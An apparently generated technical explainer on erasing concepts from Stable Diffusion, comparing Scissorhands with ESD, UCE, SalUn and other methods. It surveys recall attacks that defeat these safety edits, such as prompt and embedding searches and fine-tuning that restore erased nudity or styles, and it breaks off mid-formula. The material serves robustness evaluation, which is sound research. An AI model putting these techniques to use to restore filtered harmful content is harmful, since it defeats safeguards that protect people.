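# How hard it is to recall erased concepts from diffusion models: Scissorhands and other unlearning methods compared

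## How text-to-image models work and what it means to recall an erased concept

Concept erasure, or unlearning, changes a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept, such as an object, an artist's style or nudity. Recall means getting the edited model to generate the concept again. A recall attack is a systematic attempt to do this, and researchers use such attacks to measure how well an erasure holds. Erasure often holds up poorly under these attacks. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attacked nine erasure methods and reported that all of them were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Concepts erased with Scissorhands were the hardest to recall.

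Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. What an erasure could remove, and from which part of the model, depends on how the model turns a sentence into a picture.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing power. The diffusion happens entirely on latents, which are compressed forms of images. An autoencoder's encoder turns a picture into a latent, a small grid of numbers, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture that looks almost the same. A 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels hold.

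Training works by spoiling latents and learning to undo the damage. The training program takes the latent of a captioned picture, picks a step t at random from a long schedule, and adds random noise, more of it the later the step. A network called the U-Net receives the noisy latent zₜ, the step number and the caption c, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training then adjusts the U-Net's weights to shrink the squared error

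L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program really added and E stands for the average over pictures, captions, steps and draws of noise. Nothing in this formula refers to churches or to Van Gogh. Whatever the weights hold about churches is there because it helped to separate noise from picture when the caption mentioned one, and it has no separate compartment that a developer could simply delete.

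Generation starts from a latent of pure noise, determined by a number called the seed. The U-Net estimates the noise in the latent, and a sampling program subtracts part of that estimate. These two steps repeat, typically 25 to 50 times, and then the decoder turns the result into a picture. With the same seed, prompt and settings, a model produces the same picture each time, so a tester can keep these fixed to compare the model before and after erasure.

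### How the prompt steers the picture

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector for each one. Together these vectors form the prompt embedding. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, but the vectors can vary continuously, so the space of possible embeddings is far larger than the space of possible sentences, which matters a good deal for recalling erased concepts.

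The embedding reaches the picture by way of cross-attention, a type of layer that sits at many points in the U-Net and computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here the queries Q come from the image representation, the keys K and values V come from the prompt embedding, and d is the length of the vectors. Each location in the image compares its query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and the location receives the values mixed in those proportions. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe the cross-attention weights as a "gateway to the prompt". They found that other weights tend to contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt does not mention it. Editing the cross-attention weights can therefore break the link between the word "church" and pictures of churches while the rest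 of the network stays able to draw one.

One more device strengthens the prompt's hold. According to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion* model page, the developers of version 1.4 dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples, so the same network can estimate noise with a prompt or without. At every step the sampler obtains both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t) + α [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t)]

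With α = 1, this is the ordinary prompted estimate. The usual setting of 7.5 pushes the picture much harder towards the prompt. This technique is called classifier-free guidance. Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method reverses it by training the model to match a version of the formula with a minus sign in front of the bracket.

### The U-Net and its bottleneck

The U-Net holds 860 million of the roughly 1,033 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to *BK-SDM* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to shrink the model. The U-Net design is older than diffusion models. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces it to the segmentation of biomedical images.

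The U-Net shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) describes four encoding blocks, a bottleneck, and four decoding blocks that mirror the encoding blocks. The grid shrinks three times, from 64 by 64 cells to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, and finally 8 by 8. According to *SD-Acc* (2025), a paper on speeding the model up, a convolution that moves two cells at a time halves the grid's width and height, and the network later doubles them by repeating neighbouring values. Most stages pair convolutional blocks with attention blocks, but the innermost stage on each side has only convolutional blocks.

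The middle block, called the bottleneck, lies between the two paths. In U-Nets of this kind, its representation has 1,280 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, according to *EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025). That is 81,920 numbers, five times as many as in the latent that entered at the top, so the bottleneck is narrow only in resolution.

Information can also bypass the U-Net's middle block, the bottleneck, through skip connections. These carry the output of each encoding stage directly to the matching decoding stage, where the network appends it as extra channels. There are twelve skip connections, three for each stage. Schaerf and colleagues generated one picture while substituting internal activations from another. Substituting the bottleneck's activations had an almost imperceptible effect, whereas substituting those of one group of skip connections carried over the other picture's spatial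 layout. Kim and colleagues deleted the whole middle block, about 11% of the U-Net's weights, and saw no noticeable loss of quality even without retraining.

These results are hard to reconcile with other work, mostly on diffusion models without text prompts, in which changes at the bottleneck alter the meaning of a picture. Beerens and colleagues follow that work. They recorded activations at the bottleneck ("mid.0") and at the last downsampling block before it ("down.2.1"), reasoning that most of the erasure methods they compared modify weights "near the U-net bottleneck". "Near" can reasonably be taken to mean the middle block and the stages beside it, where the grid is 8 or 16 cells a side.

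### Why developers erase after training, and what they erase

A concept can be kept out of a model by excluding it from the training images, but the main obstacle is the computation needed to retrain. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data without explicit images, at 150,000 GPU-hours. That figure may belong to a different version, since Kim and colleagues list 6,250 days on an A100 processor (exactly 150,000 hours) for version 1.4 and 8,334 days for version 2.1-base. Either way, training takes too much computation to repeat each time an artist objects. Kumari and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*, make the same point about removal requests, and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) still calls filtering often impractical for large diffusion models.

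Filtering the training data did not fully work, either. On the prompts of I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so an expensive retraining on filtered data had removed about half. A filter that blocks finished pictures is cheaper, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. Editing the weights promised a quick fix that would be part of the model itself.

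Studies of concept erasure often test the same five concepts: Van Gogh's style, church, garbage truck, parachute and nudity. These cover the three kinds of removal request that developers expect. Van Gogh represents artists who want their style removed, nudity represents harmful content, and the objects represent anything concrete that a classifier can recognise easily. Beerens and colleagues chose these five because they are common in the literature and because edited models for them already existed. They took the weights from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who collected them for *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Most comparisons have gaps because not every method has an edited model for every concept.

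### Three claims about an erased model

"The concept is gone" can mean three different things, and papers on erasure tend to slide between them.

In the mildest sense, a concept is erased when a plain prompt for it no longer produces it, and most methods achieve this. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. Two of the methods, UCE and ESD-x, edit only the cross-attention weights. After erasure, a classifier found the concept in 4.4% and 3.6% of their pictures, respectively. Lu and colleagues explain that this proves little, because a diffusion model given gibberish still produces a coherent picture. A coherent picture with no church in it shows only that the prompt no longer leads to churches.

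A stronger claim is that no tested input brings the concept back, and the same two methods fail this test. When Lu and colleagues searched for an embedding that would restore the concept, the classifier's figures rose to 71.2% for UCE and 65.9% for ESD-x, against 0.6% for gradient ascent, a blunter method that trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The strength of this claim depends on how well the tester searched. A tester who ran only an attack that searched for prompts would have called RECE, another method that edits cross-attention, robust at 7.2%, but the search for embeddings reached 58.2%.

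The strongest claim about erasure is that the weights no longer hold what the model would need to generate the concept. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, in which the edit steers generation away from a concept the network could still generate, from destruction, in which the network loses that ability. No output shows directly which of the two has happened. Failed attacks cannot establish destruction, because a better attack may exist.

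A successful attack is evidence that the concept was not erased, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much information the tester supplied. Zhang and colleagues note that a learned embedding can represent objects that were never in the training data, so some of the "recalled" concept may come from the embedding. A test that gives the model half a picture of a church also supplies part of the answer. A short prompt of ordinary tokens supplies much less, so recall from such a prompt is better evidence that the weights kept the concept. Beerens and colleagues rely partly on such prompts to conclude that erasure suppresses concepts without removing them. AdvUnlearn, the method of Zhang and colleagues, edits the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. Beerens and colleagues note that an embedding that restores the concept must therefore exist, even if it is hard to reach with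 a typed prompt.

### Routes to recall and how testers score them

Testers can try to recall an erased concept in several ways, each of which needs a different degree of access to the model. White-box access lets them read the model's weights, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and see outputs. The table is adapted from the overview in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

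| Route | What the tester searches or changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The tokens of the prompt | Black-box for some searches; white-box for those that use the model's gradients |
| Embedding | The vectors that steer the U-Net | White-box, and a way to feed in vectors directly |
| Image or noise | The seed, a partial picture, or noise during sampling | Control of the sampling process, often with the weights |
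| Further training | The weights themselves | A copy of the weights that the tester can train |

A company that serves its model through a text box exposes little beyond the black-box part of the first row, while a model that people can download is open to all four. Recall can also happen without an attacker. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated subjects, such as people do to add their own characters or styles, can weaken or even reverse an erasure. The seed is another route to recall. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that, across many methods, erased models can still rebuild pictures of the erased concept from starting noise that could plausibly come up by chance.

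The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of generated images, in which a classifier detects the erased concept. Beerens and colleagues computed it from 500 images for each model and attack. A lower ASR means more resistance to that particular attack, to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

Researchers use two further measures to check how erasing a concept affects the model's other images. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses features from an image-recognition network to compare a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues obtained an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 0.311 on 10,000 captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Kim and colleagues got 13.05 and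 0.296 for the same model with 30,000 captions and different settings, so these scores can be compared only within one study. Lu and colleagues also use CLIP to measure how closely a picture matches the name of the erased concept, in which case a lower score is better.

Attack success rate (ASR) needs to be read alongside measures of image quality such as FID, because every attack will fail on a model that can no longer draw anything recognisable. When Zhang and colleagues applied Gandikota's method to the text encoder instead of the U-Net, ASR for nudity fell from 73.24% to 3.52%, but image quality worsened, with FID rising from 18.18 to 59.10.

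## How Scissorhands and the methods compared with it erase a concept

Comparisons of concept erasure often test the same eight methods: ESD, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not, UCE, SPM, SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands. All eight appeared between March 2023 and January 2024, and the field grew out of them. The versions usually tested change the U-Net but not the text encoder. They differ in what the model should draw in place of the erased concept and in which weights may change. Beerens and colleagues also tested RECE, which descends from UCE, and AdvUnlearn, which changes the text encoder. Both methods, and a later one called STEREO, search for ways around the erasure as part of the erasing.

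Scissorhands is the only one of the eight methods that overwrites weights with random numbers before it trains anything. Its origin partly explains this. *Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) started from privacy law, which lets people withdraw their data from a model that has already learned from it. The ideal result there is the model that training without that data would have produced. The first version of the method handled only image classifiers, and a later version added Stable Diffusion.

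Scissorhands needs a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. It works in two stages, which Wu and Harandi call trimming and repairing.

### Trimming

Trimming looks for the weights that matter most to the forget set. The direct way to measure this would be to set one weight to zero, run the forget set through the model, and see how the loss changes:

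sⱼ = E[ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ with weight j set to zero)]

Here θ stands for all the weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, and E is the average over the forget set. For a network with d weights this takes d + 1 passes through the data, which is hopeless for a U-Net with 860 million. Wu and Harandi therefore use an approximation from the literature on pruning, the practice of shrinking networks by deleting connections:

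sⱼ ≈ E[θⱼ · ∂ℓ/∂θⱼ]

The gradient ∂ℓ/∂θⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with weight j. Deleting the weight changes it by its full value, θⱼ, so multiplying the gradient by θⱼ estimates how much the deletion would change the loss. One pass through the data gives this estimate for every weight.

Take three weights with values 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and suppose that their gradients on the forget set are 0.3, 0.2 and 4.

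| Weight | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

If trimming removes one weight in three, it removes the first. The loss is far more sensitive to the third weight, but that weight is already close to zero, so deleting it would barely change the loss.

The printed formula keeps the sign of the product, which is slightly odd if taken literally. A positive score means that removing the weight would lower the loss on the forget set, so the highest scores would go to weights that hinder the model on the forget data. SNIP, the pruning method the score comes from, ranks weights by the product's absolute value. This fits Wu and Harandi's explanation better, since they describe a high-scoring weight as one that is large and strongly affects the loss. Both versions rank the weights in the example in the same order.

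Trimming then replaces the top-scoring weights with random values. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Wu and Harandi got good results with values from a uniform distribution, and workable ones with zeros or values from a bell curve. Setting the weights to one left the classifier at about 32% accuracy, even after repair. Scoring needs little data; for example, about 5% of the forget set was enough to remove two classes of house-number digits from another classifier.

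A weakness of the score is that it doesn't depend on the retain set. A weight that helps the model with every image, for example by detecting edges, will score highly on the forget set too. In Wu and Harandi's ablation test, they switched off one stage at a time. With trimming alone, the CIFAR-10 classifier fell to about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, on the images to be forgotten, the images to be kept and new ones. This was a severe test because the forget set was a random fifth of the training images and so depended on the same features as the rest. Churches or nudity should share fewer features with the other images a model has learned from, but nothing in the score confines the damage to those concepts.

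The same test shows that, at least in that early version, trimming erased the images and repair restored the rest of what the classifier had learned. With repair alone, accuracy on the forget set was 97.2%, practically the same as the untouched classifier's 97.1%. With the full method, working with a quarter of the retain data, it was 91.9%, compared with 90.1% for a classifier that never saw those images.

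### What "top-k percent" means

Wu and Harandi write that they re-initialise the "top-k percent" of the weights, and they report values of k from 0.9 to 1.0 for their classifiers. This could mean three things. If k is the fraction of weights that trimming re-initialises, Scissorhands replaces at least nine tenths of the network, which amounts to training a new model. If k is a percentage, trimming re-initialises about one weight in a hundred. If k is the fraction of weights that trimming keeps, it re-initialises a tenth of them or less.

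Scissorhands reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with k because "fewer parameters" associated with the forget set were re-initialised. This supports the last reading, since a higher k would overwrite more under the other two. So trimming overwrites a tenth of the weights at k = 0.9 and none at k = 1.0. The early version of the method used a wider range of k, from 0.7 to 0.99, which overwrites between 30% and 1% of the weights.

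The Scissorhands paper gives no value of k for Stable Diffusion. If the range used for the classifiers also applies there, trimming replaces up to 86 million of the U-Net's weights with random numbers. That is a small share of the network, but the forget loss is most sensitive to these weights, so replacing one of them does more harm than replacing a weight chosen at random.

### Repairing

The trimmed model needs further training to become useful again, but training on the retain set could bring back the erased material because the two share features. For example, a model that relearns clothed people also relearns a good deal about bodies.

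In the early version, Wu and Harandi dealt with this by alternating between the two losses. They took a step that raised the loss on forget examples, computed the gradient of the retain loss from there, and used it to update the model. They had also tried subtracting a multiple of the forget loss from the retain loss. After they erased 20 categories from a classifier trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, subtraction left 61.1% accuracy on the retained categories, while alternation left 86.8%. But they warned that alternation could become unstable too, when the forget set and the retain set push the weights in opposite directions.

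The published version goes back to subtraction and adds a safeguard. As Wu and Harandi summarise it, the repair stage is now "gradient projection-based". Training minimises

L = L_r − λ L_f

where L_r is the loss on the retain set, L_f is the loss on the forget set, and λ sets how much weight the forgetting gets. Call the gradient of this combined loss g_o, and the gradient of L_f alone g_f. An ordinary training step would subtract η g_o from the weights, with η a small step size.

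Subtracting λ L_f does not guarantee that L_f stays high. If the quickest way to improve on the retain set also improves the model on the forget set, the first term can outweigh the second, and the concept begins to return. To prevent this, Scissorhands checks each step. A step of −η g changes the forget loss by approximately −η (g · g_f), so the forget loss does not fall as long as g · g_f is zero or negative. The method looks for the direction closest to g_o that meets this condition:

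minimise ½‖g − g_o‖² subject to g · g_f ≤ 0

If g_o meets the condition already, it stays as it is. Otherwise one can add the constraint to the expression with a multiplier v and minimise ½‖g − g_o‖² + v (g · g_f). Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

g = g_o − v g_f

The closest permitted direction lies exactly on the boundary, where g · g_f = 0. Substituting g into that equation gives g_o · g_f − v (g_f · g_f) = 0, and therefore

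v* = (g_o · g_f) / (g_f · g_f)

Wu and Harandi leave v* as the solution of a small optimisation problem and do not print this closed form, but it follows directly.

Suppose the model has two weights, with g_f = (1, 0) and g_o = (1.5, 1). The product g_o · g_f is 1.5. Because this is positive, the ordinary step would lower the forget loss. The formula gives v* = 1.5/1 = 1.5, and the new direction is (1.5, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The step now changes only the second weight, which has no first-order effect on the forget loss. If g_o were (−0.5, 1), the product would be negative and the step would stay unchanged.

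When the safeguard applies, the value of λ does not affect the update. The combined gradient g_o is the retain gradient minus λ g_f, and projection removes everything that lies along g_f, including the λ g_f term. The model therefore follows the retain gradient without its component along g_f. λ matters only for steps that would already have raised the forget loss or left it unchanged, where it determines how hard training pushes the model away from the forget set.

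That push has no natural limit, because the error in a noise estimate can always get larger. Lu and colleagues' bluntest method, gradient ascent, pushes in the same way, and it also withstood their search for embeddings best.

The safeguard holds only to first order, so a large step can still lower the forget loss, and it covers only the forget examples in the current batch. More important for recall, it applies only to the loss on the forget images with their training prompts. A different prompt embedding gives a different loss, which the safeguard does not constrain. The derivation therefore does not rule out an embedding from which the repaired model would still generate the concept. If Scissorhands does make such embeddings hard to find, the reason must be how trimming and the push on the forget loss change the network as a whole.

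Researchers are still working on the conflict between the two sets of examples. In *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, Patel and Qiu (2025) treat it as a fundamental difficulty of unlearning, because conflicting gradients slow training and degrade the resulting model.

### What Scissorhands achieved on classifiers

Most of Wu and Harandi's evidence comes from classifiers, which can be compared with the ideal result, a model retrained without the erased classes. Removing two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the early version reduced accuracy on those classes from 97.7% to 0.7%. Accuracy on test images was 90.3%, compared with 91.7% for the retrained classifier. After 20 categories were removed from a TinyImageNet classifier, accuracy was 0% on those categories and 64.3% on test images, compared with 0% and 69.3% after retraining.

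Like Scissorhands, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set reached 0% accuracy on the removed classes of TinyImageNet and of FACET, a set of photographs of people at work. On FACET, however, fine-tuning lowered test accuracy to 55.8%, whereas Scissorhands kept it at 86.8%. When Scissorhands used only a quarter of the retain set, the CIFAR-10 classifier still scored 88.5% on test images and 0.3% on the two removed classes.

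The published version compares Scissorhands directly with SalUn. When the task was to forget half of the CIFAR-100 training images, Scissorhands reduced accuracy on those images to 79.7% and SalUn reduced it to 84.8%, while retraining gave 67.2%. But Scissorhands was only 84.6% accurate on the half it was supposed to keep, compared with 98.9% for SalUn. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were within about one percentage point of each other on both halves.

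Relearning time is the result most directly relevant to recall. Wu and Harandi made classifiers forget a tenth of their training data, then counted the epochs (passes through the training data) the classifiers needed to regain their former performance on the forgotten data.

| | SalUn | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs to relearn, CIFAR-10 | 24.25 | more than 200 |
| Epochs to relearn, CIFAR-100 | 41.50 | more than 200 |
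| Time to forget, as a share of retraining | 0.075 | 0.182 |
| Memory used (MiB) | 1,968.4 | 2,002.7 |

This gap is large and in the same direction as Beerens and colleagues' finding for prompts, but it does not show why relearning takes so long. Scissorhands may have removed the classifier's information about the forgotten images, or it may have made the network slower to learn in general. Timing how long both classifiers take to learn new images of the same kind would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

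### Scissorhands on Stable Diffusion 1.4

To erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wu and Harandi used about 400 images for the forget set and about 400 for the retain set, and trained for five epochs. All the retain images came from a single prompt, "a person wearing clothes".

That retain set is very narrow. Its images show what to draw in place of a naked person, but none were deliberately included to show landscapes, animals or paintings. If trimming overwrites a weight that the model needs for those, the repair step has little data with which to restore it. Repair makes five passes through 400 images, or 2,000 image presentations, after trimming that may have damaged tens of millions of weights. The choice makes sense for a quick edit of one concept, but it reduced the retain set's variety much more than its size.

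Wu and Harandi tested their edited model by generating pictures from the I2P prompts and scanning them with NudeNet, a program that detects and labels exposed body parts. They compared the model with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, with version 2.1, whose developers had filtered nudity out of the training data, and with models edited by ESD and SalUn. Their supplement prints pictures that NudeNet flagged for exposed breasts or genitalia, so readers can check whether the labels are correct. The I2P prompts are fixed, and nobody had searched for prompts that would defeat this model. The test therefore addresses the weakest claim about an erased model, that ordinary requests no longer produce the concept.

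Wu and Harandi also erased classes from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes that includes the church, garbage truck and parachute used in later studies. In both of their tasks, they measured how erasure affected other pictures. Unlearning accuracy here is the share of pictures generated for the erased class that a classifier no longer assigns to it, and the CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

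| Task | Measure | SalUn | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette classes | Unlearning accuracy (higher is better) | 100% | 100% |
| | FID (lower is better) | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| | CLIP score (higher is better) | 31.92 | 31.02 |
| Nudity, on 30,000 COCO captions | FID (lower is better) | 25.06 | 19.45 |
| | CLIP score (higher is better) | 28.91 | 30.73 |

On these figures, Scissorhands did less harm than SalUn when erasing nudity, and the two were about level on object classes. But Wu and Harandi admit that they found it hard to preserve image quality, and other researchers later measured a much larger loss. Doing better than SalUn is also weak evidence that Scissorhands preserves quality, since SalUn itself lost some. The original results establish that Scissorhands can erase a concept from Stable Diffusion, but it is much less certain how well the model still works otherwise.

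### ESD and Concept Ablation: training towards a different picture

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It needs no pictures from outside, because a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. Write ε̂₀ for the frozen model's noise estimate, ε̂ for that of the model in training, and c for the concept. Zhang and colleagues give the objective as

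minimise E ‖ε̂(zₜ, c) − [ε̂₀(zₜ) − η (ε̂₀(zₜ, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ))]‖²

The target, in square brackets, is the classifier-free guidance formula with its sign reversed, and η sets the strength. (This η is unrelated to the step size in Scissorhands.) If the frozen model estimates 0.5 in one cell of the latent without a prompt and 0.8 with the prompt "church", the target at η = 1 is 0.2. The edited model therefore learns to draw anything except a church when given that prompt.

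ESD has two common versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights and suits erasing artists' styles. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and suits erasing nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The objective has no term for any concept other than the one being erased, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why image quality suffers when one tries to make ESD more robust.

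Concept Ablation, by Kumari and colleagues, also uses the original model as its teacher, but it replaces each erased concept with an anchor chosen by the user. The anchor is usually a broader category, such as "painting" for Van Gogh's style or "cat" for one famous cat. Training makes the model's estimate for the erased prompt match the original model's estimate for the anchor, so a prompt for a Van Gogh produces some other painting. Kumari and colleagues tried the method on the key and value matrices in cross-attention, on the text embedding, and on the whole U-Net.

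ESD and Concept Ablation have the same weakness against attempts to recall an erased concept. In both, the training objective depends on the model's output for particular prompts, so the model can meet it by avoiding the concept on those prompts without losing the ability to generate it.

### UCE and Forget-Me-Not: changing how the prompt is read

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, involves no training in the usual sense. Cross-attention multiplies each prompt vector c by a matrix W to get a key or a value. UCE computes a new matrix that gives a different result for the concepts in an erase list E, and as far as possible the old result for those in a preserve list P:

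minimise Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, and cᵢ* is the vector of the replacement for concept i. Because W enters only linearly, the sum has a single lowest point, which one can write down by setting the derivative to zero:

W = (Σ_E W₀ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

For example, suppose the matrix has a single row, W₀ = (3, 1), and the vectors for "church" and "house" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The original outputs are then 3 and 1. To erase "church" in favour of "house" while preserving "house", UCE needs a matrix that outputs 1 for both, and the formula gives W = (1, 1). The edit is exact because the two vectors do not overlap. With real embeddings, which do, the solution is a compromise between erasing and preserving.

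This makes UCE extremely fast and lets it erase many concepts in one calculation. But UCE changes only the key and value matrices in the U-Net, so a vector that produces the old keys and values for "church" under the new matrices would bring back the old pictures. In the tiny example, a vector that does exactly what (1, 0) used to do exists, but it has to be larger, such as (3, 0). The real spaces have hundreds of dimensions in which to look for such a vector.

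Forget-Me-Not also changes the link between words and image, but does so by training. It uses a few pictures of the concept to train the U-Net, often only its cross-attention layers, to push the attention on the tokens that name the concept towards zero. The attention moves to other tokens in the prompt, so the word "church" has little influence on the picture. As with UCE, nothing in the objective would make the network worse at drawing churches.

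### SPM and EraseDiff

SPM (semi-permeable membrane) leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches very small adapters, called membranes, to layers of the U-Net. A layer that computed W x now computes W x + (a · x) b, where a and b are learned vectors. Training pushes the output away from the concept, much as in ESD, while a second loss term keeps the output steady for other concepts. During generation, the adapter's strength also depends on how closely the prompt resembles the erased concept, so it barely affects the output for unrelated prompts.

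This design is good for preserving everything else, but it almost certainly doesn't destroy the concept, because the original weights remain intact beneath the adapters. Anyone with the separate files can remove the adapters. Any resistance SPM shows to a recall attack can only come from how well the adapters block the route the attack takes.

EraseDiff is closer to Scissorhands, and Wu and Harandi are among its authors. It treats erasure as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains the U-Net to make wrong predictions on the forget set, by replacing the true noise in the training formula with a different kind of noise. The outer problem keeps the loss on the retain set as low as possible among the models that solve the inner problem. Like the repair stage of Scissorhands, EraseDiff addresses conflicting gradients, but it has no trimming stage and instead starts from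 the intact model and changes it step by step.

### SalUn and Scissorhands compared closely

SalUn (saliency unlearning) is the method most easily confused with Scissorhands. Both score every weight on the forget set and treat the high-scoring weights differently from the rest, but their next steps are nearly opposite.

SalUn scores weights by the size of the gradient alone, while Scissorhands multiplies the gradient by the weight's value. With the three weights from the earlier example, SalUn would choose the third, whose gradient is 4, and Scissorhands would choose the first. SalUn's score identifies the weights where a small change has the most effect, which suits a method that then makes small changes. The Scissorhands score estimates the effect of deleting a weight, and the method then does something close to deleting the weights it chooses.

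SalUn then builds a mask m, with a 1 for each weight above a threshold and a 0 for the others. The threshold is usually the median, so half of the weights qualify. Training can alter only those:

θ_new = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δθ

Here θ₀ is the original weights, Δθ is the change from training, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. Training uses wrong labels, so the model learns to respond to a prompt for the erased concept as it would to a different prompt. For example, a request for a naked person produces an image of a clothed one. A second term in the training objective preserves performance on the retain set.

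SalUn keeps half of the weights fixed and trains the other half from their original values. Scissorhands discards the values of the selected weights and then trains the whole network. Wu and Harandi say their method takes more computation because it trains all the weights.

In principle, a modest change in the weights or the prompt may be enough to undo an edit by SalUn, because the edited model remains close to the original. Scissorhands leaves no trace of the old values in the weights it overwrites, so those weights can't be restored as easily. This doesn't prove that the concept is gone, since at least nine tenths of the weights start the repair stage with their old values, and networks tend to store the same information in many places. But of the eight methods, only Scissorhands includes a step that discards information outright, while the others all use training or calculation to change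 the weights.

When Scissorhands overwrites weights, the model also loses whatever else those weights did, and the repair stage can restore only what its retain set covers. SalUn has less to restore because it doesn't discard any weights.

*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) combines the two designs. Like Scissorhands, it re-initialises weights. It scores whole neurons and re-initialises the highest-ranked ones until they account for 30% of a network's parameters, compared with a tenth or less in Scissorhands. Like SalUn, it then restricts training to some of the weights, in this case the re-initialised ones. It trains them on the retain set alone. The other 70% of the parameters don't drift, but they also keep any information they hold about the forgotten data.

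*SPARE* (2026) instead puts the edit into a LoRA adapter, a pair of small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen layer's weights. It can apply a gradient-based mask like SalUn's to the adapter, but on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of styles and object classes, it trains every adapter weight. One of its tests reduces the weight of the retain loss from 1.0 to 0.02 to see whether erasure remains stable with very little to preserve the model's other abilities. Scissorhands also had little to preserve them, since it used a single retain prompt.

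### Which weights each method changes

None of the eight methods specifically targets the bottleneck. Several focus on one type of layer, mostly cross-attention, which occurs at many depths of the U-Net. SalUn and Scissorhands use gradients to choose where to edit, so the location of their edits depends on the concept and the forget set.

| Method | Objective | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Match the frozen model's estimate, pushed away from the concept | Cross-attention (ESD-x) or the rest of the U-Net (ESD-u) |
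| Concept Ablation | Match the frozen model's estimate for a broader anchor concept | Cross-attention keys and values, the text embedding, or the whole U-Net |
| Forget-Me-Not | Reduce the attention that goes to the concept's tokens | U-Net, often cross-attention only |
| UCE | Give erased concepts the keys and values of their replacements, and keep those of preserved concepts | Key and value matrices in cross-attention, by direct calculation |
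| SPM | Push the output away from the concept and hold other concepts steady | None of the original weights; adds small adapters to U-Net layers |
| SalUn | Match the output for a different concept and keep the retain loss low | U-Net weights with the largest gradients, usually half |
| EraseDiff | Predict the wrong noise on the forget set and keep the retain loss low | U-Net |
| Scissorhands | Overwrite the weights that matter most to the forget set, then lower the retain loss without lowering the forget loss | Top-scoring weights overwritten (a tenth or less in the classifier tests), then the whole network trained |

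## Tests through the text input: searched prompts and learned embeddings

An erasure method edits the model using a handful of prompts or pictures, but a user can type any string of tokens. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, which allows about 10³⁰⁰ different prompts of 64 tokens. Trying a few synonyms for "church" by hand covers almost none of them, so researchers use programs to search. Some programs look for a string of tokens that brings the erased concept back. Others look for input vectors that do the same but need not correspond to any text.

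### What the prompt searches look for

A search needs a score that shows how close a candidate prompt comes to recalling the concept. Generating and classifying finished pictures for every candidate would be slow, so most searches compare noise estimates instead. Write T(y) for the embedding of a candidate prompt y, ε̂ for the edited model's estimate and ε̂₀ for the original model's. RECORD, the search that Beerens and colleagues developed, looks for the prompt that minimises

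L(y) = E ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, T(y)) − ε̂₀(zₜ, t, T(y*))‖²

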